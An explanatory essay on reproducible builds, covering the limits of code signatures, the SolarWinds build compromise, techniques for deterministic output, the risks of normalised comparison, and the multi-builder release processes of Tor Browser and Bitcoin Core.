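# Reproducible builds as a check on what signed programs contain

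## What a signature on a program proves and what it leaves to trust

Programmers write and review software as source code, which is text, and a build turns it into machine code, which computers run but people can barely read. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it gets the same program, bit for bit. The builder is the machine that performs the build, together with the people who control that machine, and the resulting files (programs, packages, disk images) are artifacts. Most users download an artifact that somebody else built and take a digital signature as evidence that it is genuine.

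A signature identifies who approved an artifact, but it does not show what source code the artifact came from. Someone who has read all the source still cannot tell from the signature alone whether the downloaded program contains that code and nothing else. As Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, told an audience of Debian operating system developers, no one really knows how source and program correspond, including the people who build the programs. Reproducible builds are meant to address this by letting other people check. In 2014 Schoen and Perry, in *Why and How of Reproducible Builds*, could name only two projects that worked this way, Bitcoin and the privacy browser Tor Browser. Levsen lists nearly forty participating projects.

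### From reviewed source to running program

In a messaging app with public source code, for example, engineers write code on their own laptops and collect it in a shared repository, where colleagues review each change. At release time, a builder fetches the source, along with libraries that other people wrote, and runs the toolchain on it. The toolchain includes the compiler, which translates source into machine code, the linker, which joins the pieces into one file, and any other programs the build uses. The builder sends the resulting artifact to a signer, and a web host or app store distributes the signed file. The user's device then checks the signature and runs the program. Several outside companies are usually involved, including the code-hosting site, the cloud provider and the network that serves copies to users. According to Educated Guesswork's *Why it's hard to trust software,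 but you mostly have to anyway* (2024), each of them is an opportunity for corruption.

| Step | Who could alter the program here | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | An engineer, or an intruder using an engineer's account or laptop | No |
| Fetching source and libraries | Whoever controls the repository, a library, or the network in between | No |
| Compiling and linking | Whoever controls the builder or supplied its toolchain | No |
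| Signing | Whoever controls the signing server, or has the private key | No |
| Distribution | The web host, the app store, a network operator | Yes, if the device knows whose signature to expect |
| Running | Whoever controls the device's operating system | No, because the same system performs the check |

The condition in the distribution row matters because, when a user first installs a program, the operating system can confirm that somebody with a valid certificate signed it but has no record of who should have signed it. An attacker with a certificate can therefore pass the check. Educated Guesswork notes that automatic updates are safer because the publisher wrote the updater and knows which key to build into it.

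The build is the hardest step to watch. Enduring Security Framework's *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2022), a guide from three US security agencies, calls the build environment a prime target and describes attacks that leave the repository untouched. An intruder can alter the source in the builder's memory during compilation, or on the network while the builder is fetching it. Schoen demonstrated the memory attack on Linux, using a modified part of the operating system that fed extra code only to the compiler. Text editors and hashing tools still received the original text, and no file on the disk had changed, so an engineer who inspected the builder with ordinary tools would have found exactly the source that the reviewers had approved.

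### What the signature covers

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short value called a hash. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and for the functions now in use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign an artifact *f*, the signer computes its hash H(*f*) and a signature *s* = Sign(private key, H(*f*)). A device that receives a file *g* computes H(*g*) and runs Verify(public key, H(*g*), *s*). For practical purposes, the check succeeds only if *g* and *f* are identical and *s* was made with the matching private key.

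Source code appears in neither calculation. A signer could sign a file of random noise and the check would succeed.

Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, write that a signature shows that nobody has modified the code since it was signed and identifies who controlled the code at that moment. A careful signer also confirms the identity of the developer who submits the code and that developer's authority to request a signature, and may require two or more people to approve. These procedures govern who may make a request, so if an authorised builder unknowingly submits a corrupted artifact, the request still looks legitimate. The Enduring Security Framework guide less precisely describes a signature as validating that software "has not been tampered with", which holds only for tampering after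 signing.

It is hard for a signer to find a flaw by inspecting the compiled program before signing it. Schoen and Perry give the example of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Version 3.0.2 had a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, because the programmer had written "greater than" in the source instead of "greater than or equal to". In the compiled program, a file of about 500 kilobytes, the vulnerable and repaired versions of that comparison differ by a single bit. Someone could plant such a flaw with a tiny change, and the program would still behave normally in tests.

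In the same talk, Schoen and Perry respond to the developer who objects, "I know what's in the binary because I compiled it myself!" Such a developer may be honest and still be wrong, because someone else may control the machine that compiled the program. Schoen and Perry add that outside checks protect developers too. If a tampered Bitcoin program stole its users' money, those users might not believe that an intruder was responsible.

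### The SolarWinds compromise

In 2020 this happened to Orion, a widely used SolarWinds product for monitoring and managing computer networks. Customers commonly give Orion sweeping privileges over their systems. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), the intruders entered the company's network in September 2019, rehearsed by inserting harmless test code into Orion, and began inserting a backdoor in February 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The intruders then exploited a much smaller group of them, including US government agencies, mainly for espionage. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

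*SUNSPOT*, by the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, analyses the tool that made the change. The tool sat on a build server and waited for Orion to start compiling. It then swapped one source file for an altered version before the compiler read it, let the compilation finish, and put the original back. Its makers took great care to avoid failed builds, which would have led developers to inspect the server. The tool checked that the file was the exact version it expected before swapping it, and the inserted code suppressed compiler warnings that might have drawn attention.

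Neither reviewing the source repository nor checking signatures would have revealed the malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion software. In its filing to the US securities regulator, available as Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), SolarWinds reported evidence that the code came in through the build system and was absent from Orion's source repository. The altered component then went through the normal release process, where, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), it was signed with the legitimate SolarWinds certificate. For every device that verified the update, the signature correctly showed that SolarWinds had approved the file.

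The Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021), by David A. Wheeler, finds that most of the usual security advice fails against the SolarWinds attack. "Install only signed versions" fails because the compromised software was signed, and "keep your software up to date" fails because the update carried the backdoor. Monitoring eventually worked, but the security company FireEye didn't detect an intruder in its own systems until November 2020, months after the first compromised updates went out.

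An independent party who compiled Orion from the repository would have obtained a file without the backdoor, and its hash would have differed from that of the file SolarWinds shipped. But the difference would have indicated tampering only if two honest builds of Orion were normally identical, and for most software in 2020 they were not. Orion's source was also closed to outsiders, so no customer could have tried this.

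### What counts as a reproducible build

Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, publishes a standard definition in *Definitions*. A build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts.

- **Same source code** usually means one exact revision in the repository, or one exact archive file. A version number alone is too vague if the code under it can change.
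- **Same build environment** covers the libraries and tools the build depends on, with their versions, and any settings that affect the output, such as the language setting of the machine. The publisher decides which attributes are relevant, and the project advises keeping the set small.
- **Same build instructions** are the steps themselves, which the publisher also has to define.
- **Any party** rules out a result that only the original builder can obtain. It does not require the source to be public, so a closed program can meet the definition while very few people are in a position to check it.
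- **All specified artifacts** are the files the publisher has listed. Build logs normally stay off the list. A publisher could leave a troublesome file off it as well, so it is worth finding out what a claim of reproducibility covers.

Comparing hashes is enough to test for a match, which means that two parties can compare results without exchanging the files.

The project's own members are not content with this wording. Notes from a 2025 summit session, published in Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, record complaints that the definition never settles what a build is, and that a program may reproduce for one person but not for another. Some participants thought the property loses much of its use if repeating the build takes a very particular environment. The group agreed unanimously to separate the definition from the movement's goals, but did not agree on a replacement.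 OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from an industry foundation for open-source security, already drops the standard definition's condition of an identical environment and treats information about the environment as something a person will usually need. It also has a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a result that somebody has independently reproduced. The distinction is useful because a program can be reproducible for years without anyone acting as a rebuilder, that is, repeating the publisher's build and comparing the outcome.

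### What a match shows

When a rebuilder's hash matches the publisher's, the published artifact is what the source code produces with the toolchain and environment used for the rebuild, unless something corrupted both builds in the same way. A backdoor in a compiler that both parties use would cause such corruption.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. In *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) argue that it supports no statement about the link between source and program. The cause may be a harmless timestamp or random number, or it may be an attack, and since these cases can't be told apart, they consider it unjustified to trust the program. That seems right for a user looking at two unequal hashes, but it is too pessimistic for developers. Levsen counts 4,347 bugs fixed through Debian's work on reproducibility, so people can evidently trace the causes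 of mismatches when they take the time.

A matching rebuild does not show that the source code is secure. Levsen points out that insecure software stays insecure when it is built reproducibly, as do Méndez Veiga and Hänggi. If a malicious engineer gets a backdoor past review, every honest rebuilder will compile the backdoor too and report a matching hash. Review also misses many flaws. Educated Guesswork notes that reviewers read practically every line that goes into Chrome and Firefox, yet both browsers still ship with plenty of undetected flaws.

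A publisher could also show rebuilders a clean artifact and send one particular user a different one. The usual remedy is a transparency log, a public append-only list of hashes that users and rebuilders can each check their copy against. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi hold that reproducibility doesn't benefit users until independent parties rebuild programs and the software that installs them warns about or blocks any that don't match.

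### Programs that read AI model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. A program must hold the weights in unencrypted form to answer a question, and a program that can read data can also copy it. Limits on outgoing network traffic may hinder theft, but permission to read the weights cannot be restricted to legitimate use. Whoever builds the code that reads the weights can therefore insert instructions to steal them during the build, where reviewers of the source will not see the change. Signing does not prevent this, because a company that unlocks its weights only for programs carrying its signature will also unlock them for a program altered by a corrupted builder if the company signs it.

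### Many builders or one strong one

In each of these cases, a single builder turns the reviewed source into the signed program, and everyone downstream has to trust that builder without being able to check its work. One of the two main remedies is to have several builders compile the same source and accept the program only if their results match. The other is to keep a single builder, make it very hard to corrupt, and have it sign a record, known as provenance, of what it built and how.

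The sources disagree first about whether anyone can defend a single machine well enough. In The Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One* (2013), Mike Perry argued that nobody can. He no longer believed that even an offline build machine would stay uncompromised against the adversaries Tor faces, or that signing keys would stay secret. The advice in the Enduring Security Framework guide reflects more confidence in defence. It recommends locking down every system in the build process, logging all access and separating the engineering network from the rest of the company, and it lists reproducible builds among the advanced extras. Wheeler supports both approaches. He wants organisations to protect their build systems now, though he doubts this would have stopped the SolarWinds intruders, and the only strong longer-term countermeasure he knows of is verified reproducible builds.

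Moving builds to a better-protected machine takes less work than making them reproducible. Wheeler expected that making software reproducible could take years, because so much of it needs changing, whereas a company can move its existing builds without first removing every source of variation. SLSA is a framework for grading the security of builds. Its *Frequently asked questions* says that two or more independent builders can be more trustworthy together than any one of them, but that comparing their builds is impractical in some cases and never a complete solution.

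The two answers also fail differently. A corrupted member of a group reports a hash that the others do not get, so anyone can see the disagreement, whereas a corrupted single builder can sign a false record with no second result to check it against. But the group's agreement is worth little if one person controls all of its members or one flaw affects them all.

SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes how the company made its compilation deterministic and now performs each task on temporary machines that it destroys afterwards. The company signs a record of every step and passes each job to a second environment that has no internet connection and admits few staff. An intruder would now have to corrupt more than one environment to repeat the 2020 attack. But SolarWinds runs all of the environments, and customers have to ask it whether the results agreed.

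## How two builds are made to give identical bytes

Two builds of the same source usually differ, even when nobody has tampered with either. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) divides the causes into uncontrolled inputs and nondeterminism. An uncontrolled input is a fact about the build machine, such as its clock setting or its user's name, that ends up in the artifact. Nondeterminism is variation that remains when the same machine repeats a build with identical inputs, for instance because parallel tasks finish in a different order. Developers have to find and remove every cause, because any that remains changes the file's hash.

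### A small program on two machines

Suppose a program consists of one file, hello.c, written in the language C:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
    printf("Built %s from %s\n", __DATE__, __FILE__);
}
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date and `__FILE__` with the path of the source file. Ana builds the program on 3 March 2026 and Ben builds it a day later. Both use the same version of the compiler, pass it the full path of the source file, and ask for debug information, which links machine code back to lines of source.

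| Field in the compiled program | Ana's build | Ben's build | Both, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Mar 3 2026 | Mar 4 2026 | Jan 1 2026 |
| Source path | /home/ana/hello/hello.c | /srv/ben/hello/hello.c | ./hello.c |
| Working directory (debug information) | /home/ana/hello | /srv/ben/hello | . |
| Hash of the whole file | *x* | *y* | *z* |

The source last changed at midnight UTC on 1 January 2026, which is 1,767,225,600 seconds after the start of 1970. Ana and Ben first put that number in a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH and build again. Their dates now agree, but the hashes still differ because of the paths. They then add an option that replaces the name of the current directory, which the shell knows as `$PWD`, with a dot:

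```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1767225600
gcc -g -ffile-prefix-map="$PWD"=. "$PWD/hello.c" -o hello
```

With both repairs in place, the two machines produce the same bytes and the hashes agree.

### Dates

Lamb and Zacchiroli call timestamps by far the biggest cause of differences between builds. Compilers, documentation generators and archiving tools all record them. Reproducible Builds (2015) specifies an environment variable, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, that holds a whole number of seconds since the start of 1970 and must depend only on the source. Debian takes the value from the latest changelog entry, and a developer can take it from the latest commit, the last change recorded in the repository. Build tools must write this time wherever they would have written the current one. They can keep earlier dates but must move later ones back to this value, which the specification calls clamping.

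Even if both builders set their clocks to the same time, a tool that runs near the end of a long build will still record different times, because long builds take varying amounts of time, as Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* explains. Tor Browser's developers used a library that gives programs a fixed time instead of the real one. The library did not cover milliseconds, which Firefox was writing into some of its files, so the developers set those fields to zero, according to Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two*.

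SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH only works in tools that support it. Among C compilers, GCC has supported it since version 7 and Clang since version 16. A value already set on someone's machine could change the hashes of Bitcoin Core's signed files, so willcl-ark (*guix*, 2025) added a warning to the project's signing script in July 2025.

Some toolmakers have objected that the setting amounts to lying about the time. Reproducible Builds replies that users can already set their clocks to any time. The build date also has little value, since anyone can build an old version today. Lamb and Zacchiroli would rather leave it out altogether.

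### Paths

Source paths enter programs through debug information, `__FILE__`, and error messages that name a line of source. The option in the example covers both debug information and `__FILE__`. According to Reproducible Builds' *Build path*, the option was introduced in GCC 8 and Clang 10.

At first, path replacement did not fully work, because GCC recorded its command-line options in the debug information, including the option that contained the path, such as "/home/ana/hello". According to Reproducible Builds' *How to fix the current issues with BUILD_PATH_PREFIX_MAP?*, the project persuaded GCC's developers to stop recording that option. Other software still has the same problem. Debian now adds the option to its builds by default, and a developer reports in Debian's *-ffile-prefix-map option and reproducibility* (2023) that this made packages unreproducible if they store their compiler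 options, as OCaml does.

Builders can also agree to work in a directory with the same name. This is not always enough, because some tools generate intermediate source files with random names, and the compiler records those names too.

### File order, locale and archives

Operating systems can list the files in a directory in any order. The build of PikePDF, a library for handling PDF files, collected its source files from such a listing, so the linker joined them in an arbitrary order. Sorting the list fixes this if everyone sorts by the same rules. A computer's locale, its language and regional setting, can determine whether "B" comes before "a". Reproducible Builds' *Stable order for inputs* therefore recommends sorting under the plain "C" locale, which ignores regional conventions. The locale can also change the language of messages that a build captures. The time zone can change the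 date given for the same moment, so builders usually set it to UTC.

Archives combine several of these problems, because formats such as tar and zip record the date, owner and permissions of each file along with its contents. A more careful command for packing the example would be:

```
tar --numeric-owner --group=0 --owner=0 --sort=name \
    --mtime=@1767225600 -cf hello.tar hello
```

The build sorts the files in the archive by name, assigns them all to user 0 and gives them all the same date. Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* adds that permissions may need standardizing too, since machines have different defaults for new files, and that one variant of the tar format also stores the time each file was last read.

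### Randomness and parallel steps

Many programming languages store collections of items in no defined order, so a build that writes out such a collection may order it differently each time. Parallel tasks have the same effect if each adds its result to a file as it finishes. Sorting the results before writing them fixes both problems. Data left over in unused memory can also end up in artifacts. The developers of GNU mtools, which creates disk images, prevented this by filling a structure with zeros before use.

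Some tools deliberately generate random identifiers. If an identifier only has to be unique within the build, developers can give the random number generator a fixed starting value, or seed, or derive the identifier from the source file's contents. But a fixed seed is unsuitable for generating a secret. GBrowse, a program for viewing genomes, failed to build reproducibly because the build generated a random login secret. Every user of the package received the same secret, so it had never been secret. The developers changed the package to generate the secret during installation, which made it both reproducible and safer. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported a similar case in April, in which programs written in Rust embed random bytes to protect against a denial-of-service attack, but anyone can read those bytes in the published download.

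### Processors, dependencies and sealed environments

A build may examine the hardware it runs on. Reproducible Builds' *Variations in the build environment* gives the example of systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, whose build detected and stored the machine's processor type. A compiler set to optimise for the local processor will also produce different machine code on a newer one. Naming one target processor in the build instructions removes both differences.

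Dependencies, the libraries and tools a build relies on, change over time. If the instructions ask only for "the latest version" of a library, a rebuild next month may use different code. To prevent this, developers can pin each dependency by listing its exact version, preferably with its hash, and keep the old versions available. Keeping old versions available is easy to neglect. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had previously confirmed as reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), 83% still built, and 94% of those gave identical files. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures, making them a bigger obstacle for these apps than nondeterminism.

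A sealed environment removes many causes of differences between builds by giving every builder the same operating system, user name, directory and tools in a virtual machine or container. Tor Browser's developers used one called Gitian, which by default fixed the machine name, build path, toolchain version and clock. They still had to sort file lists and set the locale, time zone and default permissions themselves. Lamb and Zacchiroli list slower builds and less freedom for developers among the drawbacks, and would prefer builds that do not depend on their surroundings. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* warns that a sealed environment may also hide a dependence on the processor.

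Containers are build artifacts too, and they usually aren't reproducible. Solarin took 2,000 code repositories with instructions for building a container image and found that 56% produced an image. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February that only 2.7% of those images reproduced bit for bit without changes, and 78.7% still varied after changes to the build infrastructure's settings. Sharing one finished image avoids this problem, but then everyone has to trust whoever made it.

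### Finding what differs

Two unequal hashes don't show where the files differ. The usual tool for finding the differences is diffoscope, which the Reproducible Builds project maintains. It unpacks both files and any archives inside them, translates compiled formats into readable text, and displays the differences. For Ana's and Ben's first builds, it would show the two dates and paths side by side. Lamb and Zacchiroli give the example of a documentation package in which a generated file had the same entries in a different order. This suggested that the input was unsorted, but someone still had to decide whether to fix that package or the widely used tool that had generated the file.

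Sometimes the cause of a difference between builds stays unknown. In 2013, three bytes of Tor Browser for Windows varied at random. Its developers could not explain why, so they overwrote the bytes during the build.

Developers can also look for causes before anyone reports a mismatch by varying the build environment. Debian's test system builds each package twice, with more than thirty variations between the builds. The second build runs with the clock 18 months ahead and with a different machine name, language and operating system kernel. The tool disorderfs reverses the order in which files appear, and reprotest automates similar tests for individual projects. Reproducible Builds' *Adding build variance* describes conventions under which the date, user name, build path and number of processor cores should not affect the output, but a project may require an exact compiler and exact dependencies.

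A variation test compares two fresh builds with each other, not with the file that users download. If an intruder had replaced that file, the two test builds would still match. Detecting the replacement requires a rebuilder, who has to recover the publisher's exact source, toolchain and dependencies. Software that passes a variation test can still fail such a rebuild, for example if the publisher used a compiler version that nobody recorded.

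Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, attempted such rebuilds for 10,449 releases of popular Python packages, excluding those with compiled components. They used two automated tools. The first produced a package for 68.0% of the releases and the second for 56.5%. The first tool failed most often because it could not identify the source repository. Of the packages it did rebuild, 15.4% were identical to the published ones, compared with 19.1% for the second tool.

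### Signatures

Rebuilders can't reproduce a signature inside an artifact without the private key, and sharing that key would let each of them sign anything. Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes three ways around this: stripping the signature before comparing, using a comparison tool that skips it, or copying the publisher's signature into the rebuilt file.

F-Droid builds an unsigned version of an app from the same source as the developer's signed build, copies the developer's signature to it and compares the two complete files. Stegerman (2023), in *Introducing: Semantically reproducible builds*, prefers this to skipping the signature during comparison, because it is easier to ensure that a tool copies only the signature than to ensure that a comparison tool skips nothing else. Many tools that skip signatures have turned out to compare too little. Skipping has another weakness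 on Android, where an app can check who signed it and behave differently depending on the result, as a contributor points out in Debian's *Clarify Android/apk situation in docs/embedded-signatures/*.

Stripping signatures also gets harder when signed files end up inside other files. A contributor to a discussion on LWN, a Linux news site, gives the example of signed Linux kernel components. If a package contains one, the signature changes the package's hash, which changes the index that lists the hash, and it also changes any disk image built from the package. Every comparison tool would then need rules for which of these resulting differences to ignore.

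Stegerman thinks a detached signature, stored in a separate file, would be much easier to handle. The artifact then contains nothing that depends on a private key, so anyone can reproduce it, and several people can sign the same hash. But publishers have to distribute the signature with the artifact and keep the two files matched, which is why dbnichol (2025), in *Just strip the signature before comparing the rebuilt artifacts?*, defends embedding. Some systems also accept only embedded signatures. Publishers can then compare unsigned builds first and attach the signature afterwards, as Bitcoin Core does.

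### Accepting files that are almost the same

Since so many rebuilds fail to match exactly, some researchers compare files after removing differences they consider harmless. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, express this with a transformation *t*, which might delete dates or put entries in a standard order. The test accepts artifacts *b*₁ and *b*₂ if

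*t*(*b*₁) = *t*(*b*₂).

In a bit-for-bit comparison, the transformation *t* leaves each file unchanged. Any other *t* is safe only if files that it makes identical always behave the same, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same.

Normalisation can greatly increase the share of builds found to be equivalent. In the Python study, it showed that 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds from matching source, and 78.9% of the other's, were equivalent to the published packages. The earlier study compared 14,156 pairs of Java packages that different organisations had built from equivalent source. At least one compiled file differed in 26.49% of the pairs. The strongest normalising tool reduced this to 13.65%, counting pairs on which it crashed as different.

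Dietrich and colleagues also tested whether such comparisons miss real changes. The worst method used a similarity score and treated two files as equivalent if they were similar enough. Given 202 pairs of files from before and after a security fix, it treated about five in six pairs as equivalent. Translating the compiled files into readable instructions and comparing those distinguished all 202 pairs. But in another set of tests, this method missed a constant that had changed from 123 to 124, because the translation left out constants that the file itself did not use.

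These tests used ordinary software changes, but an attacker would choose a change that the comparison ignores. Data in an ignored field does nothing until some code reads it, so the attacker also needs code that does so, which could be a few innocent-looking lines in the reviewed source. Stegerman demonstrated this with an Android app, described in Reproducible Builds' *hiding data/code in Android APK embedded signatures*. The app looks for a hidden payload in the block of its own file that holds the signature. Two copies, one with the payload and one without, carry the same valid signature but behave differently, and a comparison that skips the block would accept both.

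Ignoring order carries a similar risk, because a Java program can list its own functions and act on the first one. Dietrich and colleagues consider this a misuse of the language, which does not guarantee any particular order, so they treat files that differ only in order as equivalent. That is reasonable when the developer is honest, but an attacker could deliberately write a program whose behavior depends on the order.

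Removing variation during the build is safer than removing it during the comparison. If the build sets a date field to a fixed value, rebuilders can check every byte that users receive, whereas a comparison that ignores the field lets through whatever the publisher's builder put there. Vagrant Cascadian, a Reproducible Builds developer whom Stegerman quotes, doubts that weaker tests even save work, because timestamps, the difference their supporters cite most often, are usually the easiest to remove properly.

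Normalised comparison is more useful when the builders deliberately use different compilers. Even untampered builds will then rarely be identical, but Dietrich and colleagues argue that agreement between very different builds is better evidence against a corrupted compiler than agreement between builds from two copies of the same environment. However, the comparison is more complicated, and rebuilders have to trust the program that performs it.

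## Several builders must agree before release, as in Tor Browser and Bitcoin Core

Tor Browser is a version of Firefox that hides who is visiting which website by sending traffic through a network of volunteers' computers. Bitcoin Core keeps a copy of the Bitcoin ledger, checks the payments in it and can hold its user's money. Tor Browser is a target for governments and Bitcoin Core for thieves, so both projects worried about the security of their build machines earlier than most. They adopted similar arrangements in which several people compile the same source on their own machines and compare hashes before the files are released.

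### The case against a single builder

Mike Perry, who developed Tor Browser's system in 2013, wrote for the Tor Project that malware on a build machine could copy itself to tens or even hundreds of millions of computers "in a single, officially signed, instantaneous update". An unsigned reply below the post calls this a "break-once break-everywhere" attack. Attacking users one at a time requires an exploit that suits each target's browser version, operating system, processor and extra protections, but an attacker who controls the build needs no such exploit because users install the malware themselves.

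Perry doubted the safety of offline build machines because of Stuxnet and Flame, malware built for espionage and sabotage that included exploits for reaching computers with no network connection. He also listed known weaknesses in the software that handles USB devices, in file systems and in hard drive firmware. Browser makers also had trouble keeping a build machine isolated. The major ones on Windows used profile-guided optimization, in which developers run a first version of the program, record which parts run most, and use that record in the final build. Browser makers produced the record by loading popular websites, so data from strangers reached the build machine and influenced the code it produced.

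The SolarWinds attack seven years later was much like what Perry had described, and it supports his view that build machines are targets. It is weaker evidence for his claim about offline machines, because the intruders reached the build server through the company's network.

Perry's alternative was to let strangers check the result. Anyone can download Tor Browser's source anonymously over the Tor network, compare it with the public repositories, repeat the build, and report any difference under a pseudonym. An attacker trying to hide a corrupted release would have to deceive or silence these people without knowing who they are. Most users would not need to compile anything, because one rebuilder who reports a difference protects everyone who received the same file.

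A build that others can check also gives people less reason to threaten whoever runs the build machine. Tor Project's *Tor at the Reproducible Builds Workshop in Athens 2015* lists this among the main benefits. If a release engineer gives in to a threat and builds a file with a backdoor, its hash will not match the other builders' hashes. The threat achieves little unless the attacker also coerces the other builders or gets the backdoor into the public source, where reviewers may see it. The protection is weaker when the target is one user rather than all users, because an attacker could still force an engineer with a signing key to sign a special copy for that person.

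The developers also wrote that reproducibility relieved some of the pressure on them to have a bullet-proof build and signing setup. A reader asked them not to relax yet, since few Tor users can do a build. The project replied that it still secures its machines as well as it can, but that a failure there would no longer be enough to corrupt a release unnoticed. This claim is more modest than Perry's and easier to defend. In it, the extra builders are a backstop for a well-secured machine, whereas Perry had written as if no machine could be secured well enough.

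### Tor Browser's builds in Gitian

Tor Browser's first reproducible releases used Gitian, a tool that Bitcoin's developers had written for their own program. As the Tor Project describes it, a builder gives Gitian a file called a descriptor, which names a version of the Linux distribution Ubuntu, the source files and the commands to run. Gitian creates a virtual machine with that version of Ubuntu, runs the commands inside it, and saves the result with a list of every package on the machine and its hash.

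Each platform needed three descriptors. One built Tor and the libraries it depends on, one built Firefox, and the last combined the two with add-ons and translations into the packages that users download. A script then wrote the hashes of all the packages into a single text file. Every builder who produced the same file could sign it, and the project published the signatures side by side.

Bitcoin's developers signed Gitian's own list of packages, but Tor Browser's builders did not, because Ubuntu updated its packages so often that two builders' lists soon differed. Instead, each Tor Browser package contained a list of the source versions used to build it, so that people could rebuild it later. The rebuild would match only if Ubuntu's toolchain updates had not changed the output.

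Gitian ran only on Ubuntu, so the developers had to compile the Windows and Mac versions there too. For Windows, they used a compiler that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, supported only at its third tier. For the Mac, they depended on a compiler that one volunteer, Ray Donnelly, had built and put online.

Perry reported that he spent all of his development time for over two months, including several nights and weekends, watching over builds and fixing the differences between them. He had to make Firefox reproducible for four combinations of operating system and processor, and he assured Linux distributions that an ordinary package would take far less time. Two months of one developer's time is not much for a program of Firefox's size, but it covers only getting the system to work the first time. It excludes Donnelly's compilers, the earlier work on Gitian and all later maintenance.

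Some of the fixes had drawbacks. A US government standard for cryptographic software requires publishers to supply signatures for their cryptographic libraries. Firefox's build did this by generating a temporary key, signing the libraries and throwing the key away, so each build contained different signatures. Tor's developers removed the signature files, reasoning that an attacker already on the user's machine had many other ways to intercept the cryptography.

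Gitian builds also failed unpredictably because of bugs in the virtualization software, and restarting them often helped. People who tried Gitian said the process was far from deterministic, and Tor's developers gave this as one reason to prefer the name "reproducible builds". A build process that sometimes crashes can still be reproducible if every completed build produces the same bytes.

Publishing several signatures meant that a thief with one stolen key could not impersonate the whole group. GPG, the standard program for checking such signatures, could not check several signatures on one file, so users had to rename the signature files and check each one separately. The developers hoped to write a program to check them all and to add support for several signatures to Firefox's update process.

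Tor's builders still had to trust their compilers, because they all installed the same ones from Ubuntu, whose build process the developers considered much weaker than their own. The developers planned to compile the toolchain from source and then produce identical files on several Linux distributions, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every distribution. The project has since replaced Gitian with its own build tool, rbm.

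### Why Bitcoin Core moved to Guix

Bitcoin Core had the same weakness while it used Gitian. Since version 22.0 in 2021, its builders have used Guix, a package manager with instructions for building each of its packages, including compilers, from source. The project explains in its build guide that it switched so builders could audit and reproduce the toolchain instead of having to trust precompiled compilers they downloaded. Guix can build the toolchain starting from a very small program that people can inspect. The project specifies one revision of Guix's instructions, so all builders use the same toolchain even if Guix has since changed.

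Builders can take a shortcut that gives up much of this. Compiling every tool from source is slow, so Guix also offers ready-made packages, called substitutes, from its own build farm. Users can choose whether to accept them when they run the Guix installer, and the Debian package of Guix accepted them by default. A builder who uses substitutes trusts the farm's compilers much as a Gitian builder trusted Ubuntu's, and if every builder did so, all their matching hashes would depend on one build farm. Under the guide, each builder decides whether to use substitutes. The files that builders publish contain only the hashes of the finished programs, so a reader can't tell who compiled the tools and who downloaded them.

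Guix does not help with Apple's files. To build the macOS version, a builder has to extract a development kit from Apple's Xcode software. Nobody outside Apple can rebuild the kit, so builders can only confirm that they are using the same copy.

### The steps of a Bitcoin Core release

Under Bitcoin Core's *Release Process*, builders hash in two rounds because Windows and macOS use signatures embedded in the program.

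| Step | Who does it | What they publish | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag the source | A maintainer | A signed name for one exact revision | A script checks the build files for consistency |
| Build | Any volunteer | Signed hashes of the unsigned programs | The tag exists |
| Sign the code | One signer for Windows, another for macOS | The signatures, as separate files | Three builders match for that system |
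| Attach and hash again | The builders | Signed hashes of all the finished files | The signatures are public |
| Upload | A maintainer | The programs, the list of hashes, everyone's signatures | Six or more builders match |

Volunteers compile the tagged source for eight combinations of operating system and processor. Kaburu, a volunteer who built version 31.0, reports in *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide* that the Linux and Windows versions take four to eight hours on a machine with eight processor cores. A script then lists the hashes of the resulting files, and the builder signs the list with a personal key. The signed list is called a builder attestation. Builders submit their attestations to Bitcoin Core's public *guix.sigs* repository, which has a folder for each version and, inside it, one for each builder.

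Three matching attestations are enough for the code signers to act. The Windows certificate belongs to Bitcoin Core Code Signing LLC, a company the developers use for this purpose, according to the log in hebasto (2026), in *release*. The code signers put their signatures in another public repository, and builders copy them into the programs they have already compiled. Copying a signature does not require the private key that made it, so Kaburu's guide is wrong to reserve this step for people with Apple or Microsoft certificates.

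The builders then hash everything again and sign a second list, which covers the files that users will download. Without this list, comparing hashes would not show whether a code signer had changed anything in a program besides its signature, because the earlier hashes cover only the unsigned versions.

Bitcoin Core waits for six people to attest to the finished files before uploading them. Its instructions gave the wrong number for some time, until glozow (2024) corrected it in *doc* after working through the steps for the first time. The maintainer combines the builders' signatures into one file and puts it on the website beside the programs.

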